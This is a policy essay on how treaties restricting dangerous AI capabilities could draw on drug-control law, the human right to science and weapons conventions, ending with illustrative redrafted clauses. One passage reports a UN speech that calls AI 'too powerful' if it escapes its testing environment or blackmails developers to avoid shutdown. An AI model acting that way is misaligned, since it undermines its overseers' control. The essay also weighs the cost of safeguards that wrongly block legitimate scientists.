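Ketamine is an anaesthetic that usually leaves patients able to breathe for themselves, so a rural clinic without a ventilator can use it to perform a caesarean section. People also take it for pleasure, and China, which had a serious misuse problem, asked for international control. It first proposed the strictest schedule of the 1971 treaty, then in 2015 changed its proposal to the lightest, which already contained diazepam.

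WHO's expert committee advised against international control of ketamine in 2006, 2012, 2014 and 2015. Under the treaty, WHO's assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but a commission of governments makes the final decision and may also consider social and economic factors. In March 2015 the commission postponed its decision.

China's revised proposal was fairly modest. On paper, the lightest schedule mainly requires licences, prescriptions, records and reports, and doctors worldwide prescribe diazepam under it. The objection is that cautious officials might impose much stricter controls than the treaty requires. There is some evidence for this worry. WHO (2020) quotes the INCB as saying that the availability of diazepam, midazolam, lorazepam and phenobarbital had declined or stayed level in most reporting countries, although more people were living with anxiety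 disorders and epilepsy. That doesn't prove that scheduling was the cause, since poor health systems could produce the same pattern.

WHO's advice still seems right. A country with a misuse problem can control ketamine under its own laws, as China does, although smuggling from less strict countries will make this harder. A clinic without a ventilator may have no safe alternative if it can't get ketamine. Drafters who are considering adding an AI tool to a control list should therefore ask how this would affect the users with the worst alternatives, not just the large laboratories that could obtain a licence.

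### When the medical channel is too loose

North America had the opposite problem. From the late 1990s, American doctors prescribed opioids far more freely, including for minor pain. About 800,000 people died of opioid overdoses in the United States between 1999 and 2023. Many of them died from illegal heroin or fentanyl, but the epidemic began with prescription drugs. Niaz (2026), an epidemiologist at UNODC, blames the early crisis on unethical marketing and overprescription in *Opioid drugs (56) Drivers of opioid use disorders in LMICs*.

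The marketing drew on some very weak evidence. A one-paragraph letter to a medical journal in 1980 reported only four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received opioids. These patients took the drugs under supervision, so the letter was little guide to the risk of addiction for people taking them at home for months. Other authors still cited it hundreds of times, often as proof that addiction was rare. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, pleaded guilty to federal charges over its marketing in 2007 and again in 2020.

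The United States belonged to the 1961 Convention throughout and had licences, prescriptions and annual manufacturing quotas. Yet between 2002 and 2013 the government more than quadrupled the quota for oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin. Limits were based on past sales instead of medical need, so they rose too high when advertising increased consumption and stayed too low when doctors were afraid to prescribe.

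American regulators then had trouble correcting the mistake. In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to avoid high opioid doses where possible, and specified what counted as high. Insurers and state governments turned that threshold into a fixed limit, and some doctors abruptly cut the doses of patients who had taken opioids for years. The CDC revised its guidance in 2022, partly for this reason. Cautious companies are likely to treat any advisory threshold in an AI rule as a fixed limit too.

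The American opioid epidemic is a strong reason to watch who profits from a medical exemption, but it hardly justifies keeping morphine from a hospice in Malawi. Between 2018 and 2020, Americans consumed more than 20,000 standard daily doses of opioid painkillers per million people per day, according to INCB figures cited by WHO. Most western European countries consumed between 5,000 and 10,000, while most countries in Africa and Asia consumed fewer than 100. Western Europe supplied its patients without an epidemic on the American scale, so countries that consume fewer than 100 could supply far more without causing one. Niaz adds that misuse in West Africa comes largely from trafficked tramadol, in tablets well above the approved strength, and from unregulated health care. Restricting morphine in hospitals would do little to reduce either problem.

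### Four tests for a draft

The experience with medicines suggests four questions to ask about an exemption in an AI ban.

**Does anyone have a duty to provide access?** Permission doesn't help a small laboratory if no company wants the trouble of serving it. Drug control has a similar gap, since the estimates for morphine set a maximum but no rule sets a minimum. The draft could require a regulator to decide on a qualified laboratory's application within a fixed time, and to arrange access through a public host if no company will offer it.

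Any published figure for the shortage has to be based on need, as WHO recommends for medicines. Suppose 200 laboratories work on vaccines for dangerous viruses, 13 apply for a restricted AI model and 12 are approved. The company can truthfully report that it approves 92% of applications, although only 6% of the laboratories have access. The regulator would have to ask the other 187 why they didn't apply, because some may not need the model.

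**Do penalties fall only on people who approve requests?** Wrongly approving a request and wrongly refusing one can't carry equal penalties, since helping one attacker could do far more harm than refusing one scientist. But the law could protect reviewers who followed the rules and were deceived, and hold companies accountable for long delays and unexplained refusals. This protection should exclude anyone who earns a commission on approvals. AI companies also make money when people use their models, so they could face the same pressure to be permissive that existed in the American opioid market.

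The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has the right mandate, but it has more power to restrict the supply of medicines than to increase it. Under Article 9 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, it is responsible for limiting drugs to the amount that medicine and science require, ensuring their availability for those purposes, and preventing illicit trafficking. If a country exceeds its allowance, INCB deducts the excess from the next year's allowance. If a government's estimate of its needs is too low, INCB can amend the figure only with that government's consent. If the government refuses, INCB can publish its own estimate, but this doesn't make anyone buy the medicine. An AI regulator should be able to raise a limit on users when qualified applicants are waiting, as well as lower one after misuse.

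WHO's guideline says that the lack of a system for monitoring prescriptions should not prevent patients from getting medicines they need. That is right for morphine, because a diverted dose can kill only a few people, but an AI rule could not safely go as far. Giving a laboratory unmonitored access to a model that can help design a pandemic virus would be much riskier, so if the laboratory's country can't afford the monitoring, somebody else should pay for it.

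## Testing the ban against the human right to science

Drug control restricts scientists as well as patients. Most governments have promised in a human rights treaty to respect scientific research. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty concluded that a government which forbids research on a controlled drug is limiting a human right and has to justify the restriction. An AI ban that stopped medical research would need the same kind of justification.

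### What the Covenant protects

Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Governments that join the Covenant also agree to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and to take steps to develop and spread science. Lawyers call these provisions the right to science. Article 12 adds a duty to take steps to prevent, treat and control epidemics, which is a reason both to support vaccine research and to stop people from starting epidemics.

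Article 4 lets governments limit these rights, but only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the rights, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society".

The fullest guide to what this means for science is *General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The committee thinks the right belongs to people who do science, including amateurs, as well as those who benefit from it. It bases this partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Article 15 develops. The English text gives everyone a right to "share" in scientific advancement, but the French, Spanish and Russian texts give everyone a right to participate in it. On this reading, a doctoral student whose university has no agreement with an AI company has a claim of her own, even if patients would get the same vaccine from somebody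 else.

The committee also turned Article 4 into a more detailed test. If several measures could reasonably achieve a legitimate aim, a government must choose the one that restricts rights least. A measure's burdens must not outweigh its benefits, and it must respect a minimum core of duties. Limits on the content of research carry "a strict burden of justification".

Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment is influential but not binding. A government can disagree with the committee's reading of Article 4, but it must still comply with the article itself.

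### Who has to obey

The Covenant binds 174 countries, including China, Britain and France. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so it has little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. This leaves a large gap, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in the United States. If Anthropic refuses a virologist in Nairobi, Kenya has a duty to respect her research but can't order the company to serve her. The United States could give that order, but the Covenant doesn't oblige it to respect her research.

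Companies aren't parties to the Covenant either. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expects governments to make companies check for harm to human rights, and to supervise multinational companies they control even when those companies act abroad. Governments must also stop private bodies from applying discriminatory criteria in science. Britain therefore has some responsibility for how London-based Google DeepMind chooses the researchers it serves. A June 2026 report by the UN human rights office treated the duty to check for harm to human rights as the foundation of governments' obligations on AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*.

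Enforcement is weak. Governments report to the committee on their own performance, and 40 reports were awaiting its review in February 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). People can complain to the committee only about countries that have joined a separate protocol. As of that month, only 31 of the 173 parties had joined, according to a meeting summary by UN Geneva (2026). Britain has not joined, although the committee encouraged it to do so in 2025 (Equality and Human Rights Commission, *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 64*).

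The right to science gets even less attention than the Covenant's other rights. Treatment Action Group (2020), which campaigns for access to medicines, noted that scholars call it "the forgotten human right". The committee found that science was among the subjects governments covered least in their reports.

An international court is unlikely to strike down an AI treaty because of Article 15. The committee does regard the right as enforceable in national courts, and courts in some countries might enforce it. The tests are more useful before any case reaches court, because a government applying them has to explain why it needs each part of a ban.

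### The promises of peaceful exchange

Governments argue far more often about the promises on science in two weapons treaties than about the human right to science. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives members a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology. Members must also carry out the convention without hampering each other's economic and technological development.

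Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains similar promises for chemistry and goes further. Members may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and that impede trade or scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. They must also review their national rules on the chemical trade to make them consistent with the convention.

For more than thirty years, governments have disagreed about whether the Australia Group's export controls break these promises. Iran and many other developing countries say they do. They argue that a country that joins a treaty and gives up a weapon has already given exporters the assurance they are entitled to, so the Australia Group should not demand more. Its members reply that a licence requirement isn't a ban and that they refuse few applications. They add that both conventions forbid them to help anyone acquire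 the weapons, and that they can't obey that rule without checking who is buying.

The critics have a reasonable historical argument. In August 1992, as negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention ended, the Australia Group's governments promised to review their export controls, aiming to remove them for countries that joined the convention and fully complied with it. The controls are still in place. The group's defenders can point to Syria's incomplete declarations as evidence that joining the convention is weak proof of compliance. In 2004 the Security Council required all countries to have export controls on materials for weapons of mass destruction. It added that this did not alter any country's rights under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, so both sides can cite the resolution.

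The complaint seems stronger for chemicals than for biology. A chemical company's government can use declarations and inspection reports to judge a buyer. Nobody inspects laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, so an exporter's own check may be the only one.

A hosted AI model that helps design vaccines would probably count as scientific information or equipment under Articles X and XI, although the negotiators had nothing like it in mind. The articles wouldn't necessarily forbid a check on who uses the model, but a rule that shut out whole countries, whatever the user's purpose, would be hard to reconcile with them. Both articles promise exchange but provide no quick, independent way to appeal against a refused licence. Governments on both sides would repeat the old argument unless the new treaty established who decides whether a refusal is justified.

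### Law, aim and suitability

The specimen clause from the first section can now go through the tests:

> No State shall permit any AI system capable of significantly assisting biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

A ban made by treaty would still have to respect the right to science. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expects governments to reconcile their duties under the drug treaties with that right by revising their policies regularly. It found that weak evidence had been used to class some drugs as having no medical value, including cannabis, which can treat certain epilepsies. Governments would need to review their policies under an AI treaty with the same care.

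**A clear legal basis.** The clause would become law once governments put it into their statutes, but a limit also has to be clear enough to follow. The Limburg Principles, which a group of legal experts drew up in 1986 to interpret the Covenant, require limiting rules to be "clear and accessible to everyone". The clause fails this test because a toxicologist can't tell from the word "significantly" whether her software is legal.

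Leaving the decision to a company would not fix this. Under its cyber programme, Anthropic can withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion. That may be acceptable in a private contract, but a government that used such a term to restrict research would struggle to argue that the law had determined the limit.

**A legitimate aim.** Preventing mass deaths promotes the general welfare, but Article 4 requires that a restriction be "solely" for that purpose. If a government banned a class of models for everyone except its own military laboratories, other countries could reasonably doubt that welfare was the only purpose.

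**Suitability.** A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, and the clause is more likely to pass this test in biology and chemistry than in cybersecurity. In biology and chemistry, a ban could at least keep new abilities away from people who depend on the public models. In cybersecurity, it would also take away the bug finders that defenders use, while attackers kept their existing copies of open-weight models. If more flaws stayed unrepaired as a result, the clause would increase the harm it was supposed to prevent. A ban limited to writing exploits would be easier to justify.

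Bray argues in *Biological Smoke Detectors* that restrictions on AI are unsuitable even in biology. He headed information technology for an American bioterrorism preparedness programme during the 2001 anthrax attacks. He expects malicious users to train their own models on public data, out of regulators' sight, and cites WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals already sell for writing malware and fraudulent emails.

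WormGPT shows that an underground market exists, but not that the underground product is as good. A ban can be suitable without stopping everybody, since someone who has to use a worse model may fail. Bray's argument is stronger against banning an ability that anyone can already download, because such a ban mostly affects people who obey it.

### Necessity, and what milder measures can do

A government that has passed these tests must ask whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. In biology, the best source of alternatives is RAND's 2026 strategy for preventing a pandemic-scale attack. Steph Guerra describes its four layers as ways of creating friction at every stage from idea to release. The right-hand columns of the table are an assessment of each layer, not part of the strategy.

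| Layer | Cost to an honest biologist | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information, with safeguards and checks on users | Identity checks, some wrongly blocked questions | Open-weight models |
| Controlling materials, for example by screening DNA orders | A short delay | Suppliers that don't screen, and samples people already have |
| Detecting misuse early | Some loss of privacy | Preparations that leave little trace |
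| Responding fast and tracing the attacker | Almost none | Attackers who don't mind being caught |

None of these layers is enough alone, and Guerra doesn't claim otherwise. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state programme, though early detection and attribution might deter one. Because the layers have different weaknesses, they protect people much better together.

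An invented example shows how this affects the case for a ban. Imagine 100 attempted attacks that all depend on AI. With managed access, 40% of the attackers still get the help they need. DNA screening misses 30% of those, and monitoring misses half of the rest. If the layers fail independently, the number that get through is

*100 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6*

If a complete ban reduced the first figure from 40% to 30%, 4.5 attempts in every 100 would get through, 1.5 fewer than without the ban. If there were no DNA screening, 15 would get through with the ban and 20 without it, so the ban would stop five. A ban therefore looks more necessary when a government has neglected the other layers, but that neglect is a poor justification for a ban, since screening burdens biologists much less. A government that hasn't required DNA screening should do so before it claims that only a ban will work.

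The layers won't be independent. An attacker skilled enough to get past a company's identity checks may also know which DNA suppliers to avoid, in which case more attempts would succeed than the multiplication suggests. Even 1.5 successful attempts in 100 could justify a heavy burden if each might kill millions.

The outcome also depends on how a government states its aim. If the aim is to remove every possibility of AI helping an attacker, no milder measure can achieve it, so the strictest measure always passes the test of necessity. The committee's wording avoids this, because a milder measure only has to be "reasonably capable" of achieving the aim, not match the strictest one in every respect. A drafter should therefore state the aim as an acceptable level of risk, even a rough one, and compare combinations of measures against it.

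Bray would put most of the money into detection. He proposes testing wastewater and the air in transport hubs for unusual pathogens, without identifying anyone. He compares this with fire safety, where cities installed smoke detectors rather than banning matches. The proposal is attractive because it would also catch natural outbreaks, which are certain to happen.

Defensive measures such as virus detection aren't a convincing complete substitute for restrictions. Cities restrict explosives even though they allow matches. A detector in a sewer finds a virus only after it has infected people, so detection saves lives only if treatments and vaccines follow quickly. The need for fast vaccines also counts against a broad ban, because the people who would design them would be among those who lost their tools.

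RAND's strategy is for biology and doesn't transfer well to the clause's other two subjects. Wastewater testing would not help against a nerve agent that kills within minutes, though licensing precursors might. In cybersecurity, the milder measures include giving defenders early access to a new model and fixing flaws before its wider release. The clause sets one rule for all three fields, but a government would need a separate argument for each.

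For models that a company hosts, the clause fails the necessity test, because managed access and the other layers would give much of the protection while restricting science less. A narrow limit on the open-weight release of a specialised model trained on the most dangerous pathogen data could pass, because nobody can manage access to the weights once they are published.

### Who has to prove what

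Even a necessary measure can impose too great a burden. Weighing the burdens of an AI ban against its benefits would require estimates of how much research it would wrongly block and how many disasters it would prevent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the second. When the evidence is this poor, the result depends mostly on which side has to prove its case.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights treats research and its applications differently. A government that limits the content of research must meet the strict burden mentioned above. For applications, the committee gives more room to the *precautionary principle*, under which a government acts against a possible unacceptable harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Unacceptable harm includes threats to human life and damage that is serious and effectively irreversible, so an engineered pandemic would qualify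 on both grounds.

The distinction between research and its application matters for a capability ban because the ban covers building, keeping and releasing a system, and some of these are closer to research than others. A university group that trains a protein model to learn how viruses mutate is doing research, while a company that sells a chatbot to the public is applying it. Precaution is therefore a much better reason to limit public release than to limit building a model in a secure laboratory. Refusing access to a verified virologist is also harder to justify than refusing it to an anonymous customer, even if both would use the same product.

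Publishing a university's model is a borderline case. The committee holds that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results, and the trained weights may be a project's main result. But publication is irreversible. A government could reasonably stop it in a few cases, provided it explained why publishing the paper without the weights would harm science less than the ban itself.

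The committee also presumes that governments may not take away access to science that people already have. A government that thinks it must do so has to show that the step is necessary and proportionate, end it as soon as it can, and make sure it doesn't disproportionately harm disadvantaged groups. A ban on a tool that laboratories already use would therefore need better evidence than a ban on one that nobody has built yet. The specimen clause has no end date and does nothing to help laboratories that can't afford an alternative.

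A government that copied the American order of June 2026, which shut foreign nationals out of two Anthropic models, would also face a discrimination problem. The Covenant forbids discrimination by national origin, which isn't quite the same as nationality. A government may have evidence about particular foreign users, but it would be very hard to show that every foreign virologist was more dangerous than every domestic one.

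### The core of the right

Some duties come first even when a government is short of money or has a good reason to restrict science. The committee's list of these core duties includes removing laws that unjustifiably limit access to scientific knowledge, fostering international cooperation, and ensuring access to applications of science critical to health.

The first of these adds little here, because the earlier tests already decide whether a limit is unjustifiable. The duty about health has more force. A vaccine is plainly a critical application, and if scientists could develop one in time only with a forbidden model, a ban without an exemption would conflict with the core of the right. The toxicity predictor is a less clear case. Chemists could still test molecules without it, but more slowly, so losing it might delay a medicine without denying it to anyone.

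The specimen clause has no exemption, so it fails if the forbidden tools turn out to be essential. An exemption on paper might fail too, because the committee wants people to be able to get what they need, and the experience with morphine shows how little permission alone can achieve. The committee also expects governments to provide effective remedies when they violate the right, including by failing to act, so a laboratory that waits a year for a decision on an exemption should be able to complain about the delay.

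### The duty to act before there is proof

Human rights law can also require a restriction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a companion treaty from 1966, protects the right to life. In General Comment No. 36 (2018), the separate committee that interprets this treaty concluded that governments must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life from private people and companies. It also concluded that they must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state groups.

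"Foreseeable" is a much lower standard than "proven". If a government had good evidence that a model could help a small group cause a pandemic, and did nothing because no trial had yet confirmed it, it could be violating the right to life. Companies' own warnings make such a threat easier to foresee. Once Anthropic reports that a model could give a malicious user significant help, a government can't easily claim that it wasn't warned.

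This duty to act does not require governments to choose the broadest measure available, though people who want a ban sometimes treat it as settling the matter. Managed access and compulsory DNA screening also protect life, as does the vaccine research that a broad ban would interrupt. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights warns that precaution should not prevent beneficial scientific progress. In hard cases, it wants governments to make the risks public and let people take part in deciding whether to accept them. That is reasonable for a decision about a type of model, but governments can't publish every detail, because explaining exactly how a model could help an attacker would itself be dangerous.

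Under the "least restrictive" test, a government can rely on a reasoned forecast that milder measures won't be enough, as long as it gives its reasons and reconsiders when better evidence arrives. Opponents of the ban sometimes read the test as requiring governments to try every mild measure and wait for it to fail. That reading would make the right to life worthless against a harm that happens once and can't be reversed.

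Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, evidently sees no general conflict between human rights and limits on AI. In *HRC63*, his opening speech to a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Türk (2026) asked for independent verification and called on countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines". He considers AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. This objection concerns what a system can do, so it is close to the reasoning behind a capability ban.

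The speech helps less with the wording, because Türk proposed no particular red line and didn't mention biology or the right to science. He also didn't elaborate on the risks, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. His spokeswoman mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and the attack on Hugging Face in July.

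The committee on the right to science had taken a similar position six years earlier. This is better evidence because the committee's subject was scientific freedom. The committee urged governments to promote international agreements against the worst risks from science and technology, such as weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons based on AI. It also thought technologies such as AI need global rules, because separate national rules would leave gaps and deepen economic divisions.

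The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, have each ratified only one of the two relevant treaties. The United States ratified the treaty that protects the right to life in 1992, but has not ratified the one that protects science. China ratified the treaty on science in 2001, but has only signed the one on the right to life. An AI agreement that relied on these treaties would therefore not bind the United States to the duty on science or China to the duty on life, so the agreement's own text would have to include both.

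## Redrafting the clause and keeping it up to date

The specimen clause would bar States from permitting "any AI system capable of significantly assisting biological, chemical or cyber attacks". It is too vague to follow, has no exemptions, and arguably does not cover a government's own laboratories. The numbered paragraphs below, also invented for illustration, replace it. Their time limits are placeholders.

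### Narrowing the object

Biology and cybersecurity need separate wording. A rule for biology can restrict help with making a pathogen more dangerous, because few scientists need such help. A rule for cybersecurity can restrict help with the later steps of an attack, because defenders can often repair a flaw without an exploit.

> 1 (biology). No State shall make available, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to make available, an AI system that can help people give a pathogen the combinations of traits described in the annex.
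>
> 1 (cyber). No State shall make available, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to make available, an AI system that can write reliable exploits or break into networks.

This binds the government itself, as Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its members promise never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" chemical weapons (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *CWC Text Excerpts*). "Make available" is deliberately weaker. It covers publishing weights and selling access, but not building a model in a secure laboratory, which is closer to research.

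The redrafted clause permits the tutoring program, the toxicity predictor and the bug finder. It also permits a model that helps someone grow a pathogen that is already dangerous in nature. Biosecurity specialists who think ordinary laboratory skill is the attacker's main obstacle would object to allowing that model, and governments that distrust each other's military laboratories would want to ban development too. A chemistry text could follow the biology one, with an annex on making chemicals as lethal as nerve agents.

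### Adding a baseline

> 2. A system is "able" to do these things if it raises the success rate on the annex's test tasks by more than the stated margin, compared with publicly available tools on the baseline date. The biology test measures people using the system, while the cyber test measures the system alone. Testers leave a hosted system's safeguards on, but try to remove them from any system whose weights will be published.

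The cyber test needs few resources because a regulator can try an old model and a new one on the same security flaws. The biology test may need hundreds of people, so regulators would often have to rely on smaller trials and expert judgement.

The margin and the date belong in the annex, where governments can change them more easily. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, proposes a much broader ban on developing superintelligent AI. It treats its thresholds as guesses and suggests that such details might be kept outside the treaty.

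Suppose the margin is a doubling. In the earlier example, 5% of beginners succeed at first, so the limit is 10%. If each new model multiplies the rate by 1.4, the second release is legal at 9.8%, but the third is illegal at 13.7%.

Paragraph 2 permits systems that add little to what older chatbots and libraries already provide. An attacker could still combine several systems that are each just below the margin. The leading developer would object, since its model might fall just above the margin while a rival's falls just below.

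### Purposes and conditions

> 3 (biology). Paragraph 1 does not apply to access for preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, for protection against biological weapons, or for testing safeguards.
>
> 3 (cyber). Paragraph 1 does not apply to access for repairing software, responding to attacks, reporting flaws to people who can fix them, or testing a system with its owner's permission.

Vaccine developers and penetration testers can now use the full model. The word "owner" also lets a researcher who has bought a router test it without asking the manufacturer, and some manufacturers would object. But attackers can claim any of these purposes, so the exemption needs conditions.

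> 4. Access under paragraph 3 is lawful only for named users, through a declared host that keeps a record of each session. The regulator must decide on a complete application within 30 days, or within five days if it concerns cybersecurity. It must find a host for any qualified applicant whom no company will serve. A refused applicant may appeal to an independent body. During an outbreak or a cyber attack, the host may admit more users at once, up to the number in the annex, but must notify the regulator the same day.

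Most of this adapts the conditions on Schedule 1 chemicals. It includes a duty to find a host because permission alone did little for patients who needed morphine. A small laboratory without a corporate contract can now insist on an answer. A trusted employee could still misuse the model, and an approved hospital couldn't run it on its own machines. Drug companies would object to the session records, and AI companies would object if the regulator told them whom to serve.

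### Counting wrongful blocks

Testers leave a hosted system's safeguards on, so a developer can comply with paragraph 1 by adding filters, and the easiest way to be sure of passing is to block too much.

> 5. Every three months, a developer that relies on safeguards to comply with paragraph 1 publishes the share of legitimate requests that those safeguards block in each field of work, as measured by outside testers. It notifies the regulator of any large change within four working days. Each year the regulator publishes how many laboratories and security teams need restricted access and how many have it.

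The first two intervals come from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in which ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes quarterly disclosures on automated AI research. The short deadline is useful because a quarterly figure could easily miss a change like the one in Opus 5.5's filters, which took a week.

Companies are unlikely to report this consistently unless a law requires it. The OPCW has the relevant expertise in chemistry, but as Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, it can't compel a company to submit its model evaluations for outside review.

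Paragraph 5 permits no new use, but it gives a blocked virologist evidence for a complaint. Surveys will still miss some people who have stopped asking. Companies would object that attackers could use the figures to find the most permissive model. They could largely avoid this risk by publishing averages and giving the details only to the regulator.

### How the chemical weapons list changed in 2019

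A ban with a fixed baseline becomes broader as free models improve, so keeping it narrow depends on how easily governments can change it.

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two procedures for changing the treaty. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if at least a third of the members support considering the proposal. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, and any one government can block it by voting no. If the vote succeeds, every country that voted for the amendment must ratify it.

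Changes to the lists of chemicals follow a simpler procedure, as do most technical changes to the annexes:

1. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a smaller group of members, recommends adopting or rejecting it.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and nobody objects within another 90 days, the members have approved the change.
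4. If anyone objects, the full conference decides at its next session. It can do so by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus, so a single objection causes delay but doesn't block the change.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

Members first changed the lists this way after attackers used Novichok in Salisbury, England. The table takes the decisions from Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), the date of the objection from Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, and the last date from the OPCW (2019).

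| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichok-type chemicals | 0 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 10 April 2019 | Russia objects | 176 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the proposal, along with a Russian one | 407 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

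The objection added roughly eight months to a change that would otherwise have taken about 360 days. Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018. It later adopted the joint wording for two of its five items and dropped another that the OPCW's staff considered unsuitable, according to Costanzi Research, a chemistry group that had recommended the compromise. Members then accepted both proposals by consensus.

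This was fast for a treaty, but the case was unusually easy. A nerve agent had killed someone, and almost nobody had a commercial reason to want the chemicals. Australia's regulator found no past or current interest in making or using them there, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. But an AI capability proposed for restriction would probably have thousands of honest users. The 2019 decisions also only added chemicals, so they are little evidence of how readily governments would remove something.

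Even 360 days may be too slow for AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports that Anthropic's founder expects Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones so closely. Withholding a model may therefore keep a capability scarce for longer, so a reviewer shouldn't assume a fixed lag. On either estimate, a capability that was rare when a government proposed a change could be free to download within 600 days.

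An AI annex could keep the simplified procedure but shorten it:

> 6. The technical body may change the annexes. A change takes effect after 60 days unless a third of the members object.

The body could draw on government AI safety institutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving a network of these institutes the authority to pause development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that would restrict AI training far more broadly and let members of an executive council veto a technical body's decisions. A veto reassures governments, but it might let one of them stop an overdue correction. Paragraph 6 permits quick corrections in both directions, though the body could make a bad one. Governments that dislike being bound by a change they opposed would object.

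### Yearly revision and expiry

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise their control lists every year, and this has worked well for some simple numerical limits. In 2006 the arrangement controlled computers faster than 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a measure of processing speed. By 2024 the limit was 70, about 93 times as high, because ordinary computers had become much faster. Under the old limit, exporters would have needed licences for ordinary computers.

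But meeting every year doesn't guarantee that mistakes are corrected every year. Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement need consensus, so an old restriction stays in place until the members agree to change it. The faulty wording on intrusion software lasted four years, even though the members met every year.

An expiry clause reverses this, because the restriction ends unless governments renew it. But renewal can become routine. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily placed fentanyl-like chemicals in Schedule I for two years. Congress kept extending the measure, sometimes by only a few weeks, until the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in 2025. The deadlines forced Congress to vote, but they didn't require anyone to show what the restriction was achieving or how much it hindered researchers.

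Other AI proposals set different durations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan to stop training new frontier models for about ten years by making chips that can only run existing ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A long or open-ended term makes more sense for systems that people might be unable to control than for help with exploits, which defenders need and which may soon be common.

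> 7. The restriction in paragraph 1 ends after one year for cyber and two years for biology unless two-thirds of the members voting renew it. They may renew it only after the technical body has published what the restriction still withholds and how it burdens legitimate users. If the vote is late, the ban on publishing weights continues for up to six months.

Biology gets more time because human trials are slow. The six-month extension keeps the ban in force while diplomats negotiate, so that a developer can't publish a restricted model during a brief lapse.

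Paragraph 7 permits everything in paragraph 1 unless two-thirds of the vote is for keeping the restrictions. A bloc of governments could let a useful restriction lapse to gain something on another issue. People who want a permanent ban would object, and so would developers who have to plan products around a vote.

Emergency orders need a much shorter limit. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) followed the American order of June 2026, which kept two models offline for 18 days. An emergency order could expire after a week unless an independent body found evidence for it, and it could be limited to the dangerous function.

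### Lifting a restriction automatically

A year is still a long time to withhold something that attackers can download for free. A trigger could lift the restriction sooner:

> 8. If anyone can download a system that exceeds the margin in paragraph 2, the technical body confirms this within 30 days. In cyber, other developers may then make available systems that are no more capable than that one. In biology, they may do so after 90 days unless the members vote to keep the restriction.

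The words "no more capable" in paragraph 8 prevent a model published outside the agreement from becoming a new baseline that other developers may exceed. Suppose the limit is a 10% success rate and someone outside the agreement publishes a model that brings beginners to 13.7%. Other developers may then match the 13.7%, whereas a doubling from that new baseline would allow them to reach 27.4%.

The technical body also has to test the free model with the same kind of user. Even if an expert can get a working exploit out of it after a week of adjustments, beginners may not be able to, in which case the restriction still withholds something from them.

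The main objection to a trigger is that it rewards whoever releases first. A developer who wants the ban gone could publish a model and end the restriction for everyone, and a more cautious company might hurry because it expects a rival to do this. If the developer is in a member country, the government can remove much of the reward by barring that developer from selling the capability for a year while its competitors are free to sell it. That doesn't work against an anonymous leak or a developer in a country that never joined.

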